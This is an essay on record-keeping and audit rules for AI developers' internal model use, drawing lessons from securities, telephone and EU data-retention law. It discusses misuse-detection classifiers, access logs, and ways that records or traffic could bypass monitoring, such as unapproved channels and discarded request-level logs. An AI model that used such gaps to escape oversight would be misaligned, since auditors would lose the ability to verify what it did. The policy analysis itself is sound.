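An OpenAI manager gave Axios the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and, in a later one, asks about remote access or which security tools could detect it. Neither question is necessarily alarming on its own.

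The contrast didn't last long. Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that by September 2, Anthropic was dropping its requirement after businesses objected. The replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, also lets customers hold the data. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and sends its flags directly to the customer, whose staff review them. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no retention.

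Both companies thus ended up with designs in which the provider's staff don't read the text, but neither design works from metadata alone. The classifier still has to read the conversations. Somebody also has to store them long enough for the classifier to compare one with another, even under "zero data retention", which means only that the provider keeps no copy.

The same arrangement could work for internal use, with the developer in the customer's position and an auditor in OpenAI's. The developer would store its employees' prompts, the auditor would choose a classifier to run on them there, and the auditor would receive the time, category and severity of each flag. For serious flags, the auditor could demand to read the text in a secure room. OpenAI can be confident that its classifier covers every customer request because those requests run on its own servers. An auditor would have no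 such assurance about a developer's internal traffic, and would need independent counts or hashes to check that nothing had bypassed the classifier. The auditor should also receive the flags directly, because the developer could ignore them if they went only to the developer, as in Anthropic's design.

### An access log and a disputed discovery

On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced that roughly 950 Claude agents had found a repeating DNA pattern in viruses that infect bacteria. Nobody knows what the pattern does, but it resembles part of the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had not published its findings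 but had shared some of them with Claude while writing code and drafting manuscripts. Mestre was concerned that Anthropic had used this information to train later models.

Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that Mestre doesn't allege that the company deliberately took his work, and that he says he can't demonstrate that it did.

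An access log could provide good evidence about the biology team without an auditor having to open any transcripts. The auditor would list everyone who had worked in the group since it formed in the spring and check whether any of their accounts ever had permission to read user transcripts. If none did, Anthropic's statement would be well supported. The auditor could then check whether any account inside or outside the team, including those of automated programs, had opened Mestre's conversations. Anthropic promised on the support page for its 30-day policy to log human access to retained data, so it evidently knows how to keep such a log.

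The log would have to be complete and cover copies of the transcripts. If another team had exported transcripts to a research database, the biologists might have read them there without leaving an entry in the original log. An employee with legitimate access could also have mentioned the idea to them in conversation.

Checking Anthropic's statement about training requires different records. A log showing that no training job had ever read the store of user transcripts would be strong evidence. To rule out that Mestre's text entered the training data by another route, an auditor would have to search that data for it, which means examining content.

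None of this would establish who had the idea first. Metadata could show that Mestre used Claude on a certain day in 2025, but not what he wrote. His transcripts could show that, if he agreed to open them, as could a dated draft of his dissertation. Even proof that he was first wouldn't show that Anthropic had learned from him, since two groups can notice the same pattern independently. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the New York Times that "many of us" know about these systems. A clean access log would show that the biology team hadn't read Mestre's transcripts, but not that Anthropic found the pattern first.

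Mestre thinks it more likely that the search relied on more human direction and prior knowledge than Anthropic's account suggests. Answering this question about internal use would mostly require the content of the sessions. In its technical report, Anthropic counts 949 agent sessions, 215.6 million tokens and 21.5 hours, and says the search ran without human intervention before the scientists directed a second phase of analysis. Inference-job records could confirm those totals but couldn't show whether the opening prompt had told the agents where to look.

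The text of the whole search would fit in less than a gigabyte, at four bytes per token. An auditor could read the opening prompt in minutes and use software to search the rest for hints from the scientists. The auditor would find it much harder to establish from the transcripts what Claude knew about these enzymes before the search began.

Anthropic's denial did not satisfy Mestre, who has said he will stop using Claude, according to Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026). An independent check of the access log might not have changed his mind about the discovery, but it would have given him evidence about his transcripts beyond the company's word.

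## What record-keeping rules in securities and telecommunications show

Anthropic can show who opened a user's transcripts only if it chose to log that access. American stockbrokers, by contrast, must follow federal rules dating from the 1940s that specify which records to make and keep, so investigators have had decades to discover where the rules fail. Telephone companies have had similar duties, though the EU's highest court struck down the European ones.

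### What brokers must record

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, divides brokers' record-keeping duties between two rules. Rule 17a-3 covers which records a broker must make, and Rule 17a-4 covers how long the broker must keep them and in what form.

The first rule, eCFR's *Records to be made by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, requires a daily list of every purchase and sale, including the price, the account and the name of the other party. A broker must also write a memorandum of each order, even one it never carried out. The memorandum gives the time the order arrived, the time the broker passed it on, any change or cancellation, and the employee responsible for the account. The rule also covers events inside the firm, because it requires a memorandum of instructions between the firm's own partners and employees.

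The retention periods are in eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*:

| Record | Minimum period |
|---|---|
| Daily list of trades, and ledgers | 6 years |
| Order memoranda and trade confirmations | 3 years |
| Business communications, including internal ones | 3 years |
| Terms of a customer's account | 6 years after the account closes |
| Reports on unusual activity in customers' accounts | 18 months |
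| Compliance manuals | 3 years after the firm stops using them |
| Charter and minute books | Life of the firm |

Brokers therefore have to keep the text of their business messages, and for longer than the one year suggested earlier for the text of AI prompts. The SEC's *3235-0279 Supporting Statement (2025 Extension)* (2025) describes the required records as largely standard ones that any prudent business would keep. A prudent AI developer would probably keep its scheduler records even without a rule, but it is less clear that it would keep its agents' transcripts.

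From 1997, a broker that stored these records electronically had to use a format that prevented anyone from rewriting or erasing them. Since January 2023, it may instead use a system that allows changes but keeps a time-stamped history of them. If a clerk corrects a price from $40.10 to $40.01, the system must keep the clerk's identity, the time of the change and enough information to re-create the original record. The broker still runs the system, and the rule doesn't require the broker to deposit hashes with an outside party.

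WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) points out that the history of changes has to cover only final records. A broker must preserve changes to its finished daily list of trades, but not every update during the day. The same limit in an AI rule would be a serious loophole, because a developer could preserve a daily total of tokens and throw away the request-by-request records behind it.

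A broker must also be ready to hand over any stored record immediately. A senior executive or an independent outsider must promise in writing to supply the records if the firm fails to. A cloud company that stores the records must file its own undertaking, such as a promise not to obstruct the SEC's access. A firm that leaves the business must still keep its old records for the rest of the required period.

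### Messages that never reached the archive

These rules protect only the messages that enter the archive. In the late 2010s, staff at many brokerages did business by text message and WhatsApp on their own phones, and their employers kept no copies. In December 2021, JPMorgan's brokerage arm agreed to pay the SEC $125 million. It had received document requests in numerous SEC investigations and had often answered them without searching employees' personal devices.

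Many more cases followed. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) puts the total since fiscal year 2022 at 95 actions and $2.3 billion in penalties, or about $24 million per action. In August 2024 alone, 26 firms agreed to pay more than $390 million. According to FX News Group's *SEC fines 26 broker-dealers and investment advisers more than $390M*, each of those investigations found that the practice was pervasive and longstanding. Supervisors and senior managers, who were supposed to enforce the rule, took part. A-Team Insight's *SEC Penalizes Twelve Firms for Recordkeeping Lapses, Totalling $63 Million in Fines* describes another round, announced in January 2025, shortly before SEC chair Gary Gensler stepped down.

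Staff caused these gaps by sending messages outside the approved channel, which required no tampering with an archive. Even an unalterable disc would have preserved only the messages sent through that channel. Engineers who use personal AI accounts for work would leave the same kind of gap. The SEC's penalties don't show how much evidence went missing, because they cover only the firms it caught.

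The SEC's new leadership thinks its predecessors overdid these cases. In the April 2026 release that gave the totals, it said the cases had identified no direct harm to investors. This is a fair complaint about priorities, because a regulator that spends years fining firms for missing texts has less time for fraud. But it is weak evidence that the missing messages were harmless, since nobody can check them for harm. The rule still stood in July 2026, though Law360's *SEC's 2026 Agenda Eyes Exec Comp, Recordkeeping Reforms* reports that the SEC is considering changes to brokers' record-keeping requirements.

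The way the SEC set the penalties may be worth copying. According to Carlton Fields' *SEC Penalties for Off-Channel Communications*, an SEC enforcement official said self-reporting affected penalties more than any other factor. Other factors were the size of the firm, the number of people involved and the firm's efforts to comply. An AI regulator would need self-reporting even more than the SEC does, because outsiders have few ways to notice a gap in the records.

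### One record of every order

Each broker's archive covers only that broker's part of a trade, but an order may pass through several firms and exchanges. On May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, and regulators took almost five months to publish a full account. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to build a single database, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), which they finished in 2024.

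The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains how the consolidated audit trail works. Suppose a customer asks one broker to buy 10,000 shares, and that broker sends the order to a second, which splits it between two exchanges. Each firm reports what it received and what it passed on, using its own order identifiers. The database links these identifiers so that a regulator can follow the order from the customer to the final trades. It also records changes and cancellations, which investigators need to catch traders who place orders they intend to withdraw. An older system, in which regulators request data from brokers, covers only completed trades.

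Before the Consolidated Audit Trail, regulators had to merge several sources by hand, and sometimes couldn't match records because they lacked a common identifier. AI developers could easily create the same problem. If the scheduler, the model server and the agent's software each assign their own job numbers, an auditor may be unable to connect an engineer's request with the code change it led to. A shared identifier takes little work if the developer adds it at the start.

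Matching also requires accurate clocks. Under a proposal described in Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), most brokers' and exchanges' clocks would have to stay within 50 milliseconds of federal standard time, and firms would keep logs of their clock checks for three years. For an agent's overnight task, a one-second tolerance would probably be enough.

The CAT has cost far more than planned. In 2016 the SEC estimated its running costs at $55.8 million a year, but the exchanges' initial budget for 2025 was over $248 million. After cost-cutting, the 2026 budget is about $156 million. A major reason is that the 2016 plan expected about 14.6 trillion records a year, and the system took in 154 trillion events in 2024. A developer that logged 100 million requests a day would produce about 36.5 billion records a year, less than one four-thousandth of the CAT's 2024 volume.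 A shared database of AI developers' metadata would therefore be much smaller, but the CAT's overruns are a good reason to distrust early estimates of what such a database would cost.

The other dispute was about privacy. The original plan would have collected investors' names, addresses, birth dates and social security numbers. The American Securities Association, a trade group, called the database "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). SEC commissioner Hester Peirce calls the system "perilous to privacy" and hopes for a wider rethinking of financial surveillance (Peirce, 2026, *Statement by Commissioner Peirce on the Costs, Risks, and Privacy Concerns*).

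The SEC removed personal data from the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) in stages, starting with social security numbers in 2020. Since January 2026, the CAT has not had to collect any information that identifies customers. Regulators can still use a code to follow one customer's trading across brokers, but they have to ask a broker for the customer's name. Replacing names with codes in AI usage logs would work in much the same way, and the CAT suggests this is practical on a very large scale.

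On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed taking over the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) from the 29 exchanges and associations responsible for it. Congress, rather than the industry, would fund it, and brokers and exchanges would keep reporting substantially the same data. The existing arrangement continues for now, as the proposal is open for public comment until January 25, 2027. In *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, SIFMA, a trade body for brokers, blames much of the trouble on the existing system's funding and insular governance. Several of the CAT's critics therefore want to change who controls it rather than abolish it.

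### Telephone records in the United States

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) requires telephone companies to keep records of toll calls, which cost extra on top of basic local service. For 18 months, a company must be able to provide the caller's name, address and number, the number called, and the date, time and length of the call. The rule does not cover what anyone said. The FCC extended the period from six months to 18 in 1986 at the request of the Justice Department, which wanted the records for criminal investigations.

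The rule remained in force but lost much of its value as telephone companies gradually moved their customers to flat-rate plans. It covers the records needed for billing toll calls, and under those plans the companies no longer billed calls individually. By 2006 the Justice Department was telling the FCC that the rule had become much less useful. Privacy groups led by the Electronic Privacy Information Center petitioned the FCC to abolish it in 2015, and the FCC does not appear to have granted the petition.

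An AI logging rule that copied this design, by requiring developers to keep billing records, would miss their internal use of their own models, which outsiders can't see. Companies don't bill their engineers for that use. The duty to keep records should apply whenever the model runs, whether or not anyone is billed.

### The European directive and its annulment

The EU went further with its 2006 Data Retention Directive, adopted after the bombings in Madrid and London. Every member state had to make telephone and internet companies keep data on who contacted whom, when, for how long, by what means and from where, for all customers. Each state chose a retention period between six months and two years. Like the American rule, the directive excluded the content of communications.

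On April 8, 2014, the Court of Justice of the European Union declared the directive invalid in *Digital Rights Ireland*, a case brought by a civil liberties group. The judges accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim and that retained data could help. They also noted that the directive left content alone. But they found that the metadata, taken as a whole, could reveal people's habits, movements and social relationships in detail, and that the directive interfered with privacy far more than was strictly necessary. They identified several faults:

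- It covered practically everybody in Europe, including people with no link to serious crime, and made no exception for professional secrets such as a lawyer's contacts.
- It set no clear limits on which officials could use the data and for what, and did not require a court or independent body to approve access first.
- It allowed up to two years of retention without distinguishing between kinds of data according to their usefulness.
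- It did not ensure strong enough security or the destruction of the data at the end of the period, and did not require companies to keep the data inside the EU.

The court has since applied similar reasoning to national laws. In 2016 it rejected retaining everyone's traffic and location data to fight crime. In 2020 it allowed some exceptions, including temporarily retaining everyone's data during a serious threat to national security, and retaining data from particular groups or places. The court is more lenient about IP addresses. In 2024 it accepted that states may require providers to keep them even for pursuing ordinary offences, if strict safeguards stop anyone from using them to build a picture of a person's life.

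As of 2026, the EU has no general retention duty to replace the directive, and national laws differ. The European Commission consulted on new common rules in 2025, aiming to propose them in 2026, but the European Parliament and the member states would have to agree to any proposal. Germany's governing parties agreed in 2025 to require that IP addresses be kept for three months, a much narrower measure than the directive.

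### Citizens' data and a company's own records

The European court objected to storing information about nearly the whole population in case the police later wanted some of it. A log of internal AI use mainly records what one company did with its own product. The company has no private life, and a legislature can regulate its business because of the risks it creates. An AI logging duty is therefore much more like the brokers' rules than like the directive.

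The American experience supports distinguishing records of business activity from investors' personal details. Brokers have had to keep their internal communications for decades, and the recent argument is over the size of the fines for failing to do so. The angriest privacy objections to the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) concerned investors' personal details, which the SEC could remove while still keeping the order records.

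Ansari considers monitoring individual queries closer to surveillance than to financial reporting, which is an objection to this comparison. The objection is strongest for customers' prompts, which may reveal things about people that no telephone company's records would show. It also applies to some extent to a developer's own staff. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania's courts had failed to protect an employee whose employer had read his messages. Among other things, the courts had not established whether the employer had warned him in advance how extensive the monitoring would be.

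But brokers' archives also contain named employees' messages, so the comparison with finance holds despite Ansari's objection if the duty to keep records covers only work. The objection barely applies to a record that model 7 processed 40 million tokens on a Tuesday. For the text of prompts, a logging law could address the faults that the EU court found in the directive by setting shorter retention periods for more sensitive records, requiring independent approval before an outsider reads any text, protecting legal advice, and making the developer destroy the text on time.

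### The missing second party

A regulator can test a broker's records because others have records of the same events. Suppose one broker buys 500 shares from another at $40. Each broker's books name the other. The exchange has a record of the order, and a clearing house has a record of moving the shares and the $20,000. If the buyer deletes its entry, the other records remain. Rule 17a-3 also requires brokers to record shares that failed to arrive and any difference between their books and the securities they count.

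Telephone calls often leave two records as well. When a customer of one company calls a customer of another, both companies handle the call and have had reason to measure it, because they have traditionally charged each other for completing calls. If both customers use the same company, that company may have the only record apart from those on the customers' own phones.

Internal inference is like a phone call between two customers of the same carrier, except that the customers are also the carrier's employees. The developer employs the engineer, runs the agent and the model server, and writes the log. Unlike a securities trade, a request requires no payment or delivery. A cloud provider can confirm how many machines were running, but it has no record of individual requests to compare with the developer's log. The closest equivalent to a delivered share is the code the agent changed, which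 is stored in the developer's own repository.

An outside record also helps only if somebody asks for it. Bernard Madoff's firm invented trades for years and sent its clients false statements. In 2009 the SEC's inspector general reported that the agency's examiners had never verified the trades with an independent party. One client's statement for January 2005 listed about $2.5 billion in shares of large companies, while Madoff's account at the central depository held less than $18 million of them. Comparing the two would have exposed the fraud. An AI regulator trying to check a developer's record of one night's inference in this way would usually have no outside party to ask.

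Of the brokers' rules, the one requiring a change history would be the most valuable for AI developers. A broker's change history is a backup, since the seller and the exchange can often expose a missing trade. For an AI developer, it may be the only protection against secret edits, so an outsider would have to hold the latest hashes, which the SEC has never needed to require of brokers.

### What an AI rule could copy

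| Feature | In the securities industry | For internal AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed retention periods | 3 or 6 years for most records | Could transfer directly |
| History of every change | One of two permitted storage methods | Could transfer, with hashes held outside the company |
| Prompt production | A named person promises to supply records | Could transfer, if the law names a regulator with the right to ask |
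| Penalties for gaps | About $24 million per action for unrecorded messages | Could transfer, but gaps are harder to notice |
| Standard events | Common definitions of orders and trades | Would need new definitions |
| Matching with other parties | Sellers, exchanges and clearing houses | Mostly absent |
| Routine examination | A condition of being in business | Mostly absent |

Fixed retention periods are the easiest feature to copy because they depend only on the law. Requiring firms to produce records promptly is nearly as easy. The undertaking from an outside storage company would suit AI developers well, since many of their logs sit on rented servers. A named executive who has promised to produce the logs also has a personal reason to check that they exist.

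Penalties would need to be larger than those in current AI laws. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would pay for less than two days of OpenAI's search through its agents' past actions, so a developer with something to hide might reasonably prefer to pay the fine. The SEC's average of $24 million would also be small for the largest developers. That is a good reason to scale fines to revenue, or to penalize a gap in the records more severely if it covers a period that investigators had already asked about.

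A less obvious difficulty is that AI developers have no agreed unit to report. In the securities industry, people agree on what an order is, and detailed specifications set out how to report one to the CAT. The overnight agent's work could count as one task, 300 requests or several sessions, and a subagent might or might not need its own entry. Unless a rule defined the unit, two developers with identical activity could report totals that differed a hundredfold.

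Routine examination is the hardest feature of securities regulation to reproduce for AI developers. A broker has to register with the SEC, and nearly all brokers that deal with the public must also join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the industry's self-regulator, which generally examines each firm at least once every four years. Either body can bar a firm from the business. An AI developer needs no licence to run a model on its own machines, and even the Illinois audit law doesn't require it to keep usage logs. An examiner who regularly asked for past records would find a broken logging system long before an accident exposed it. Legislators could require the few largest developers to undergo such examinations without licensing the whole industry.
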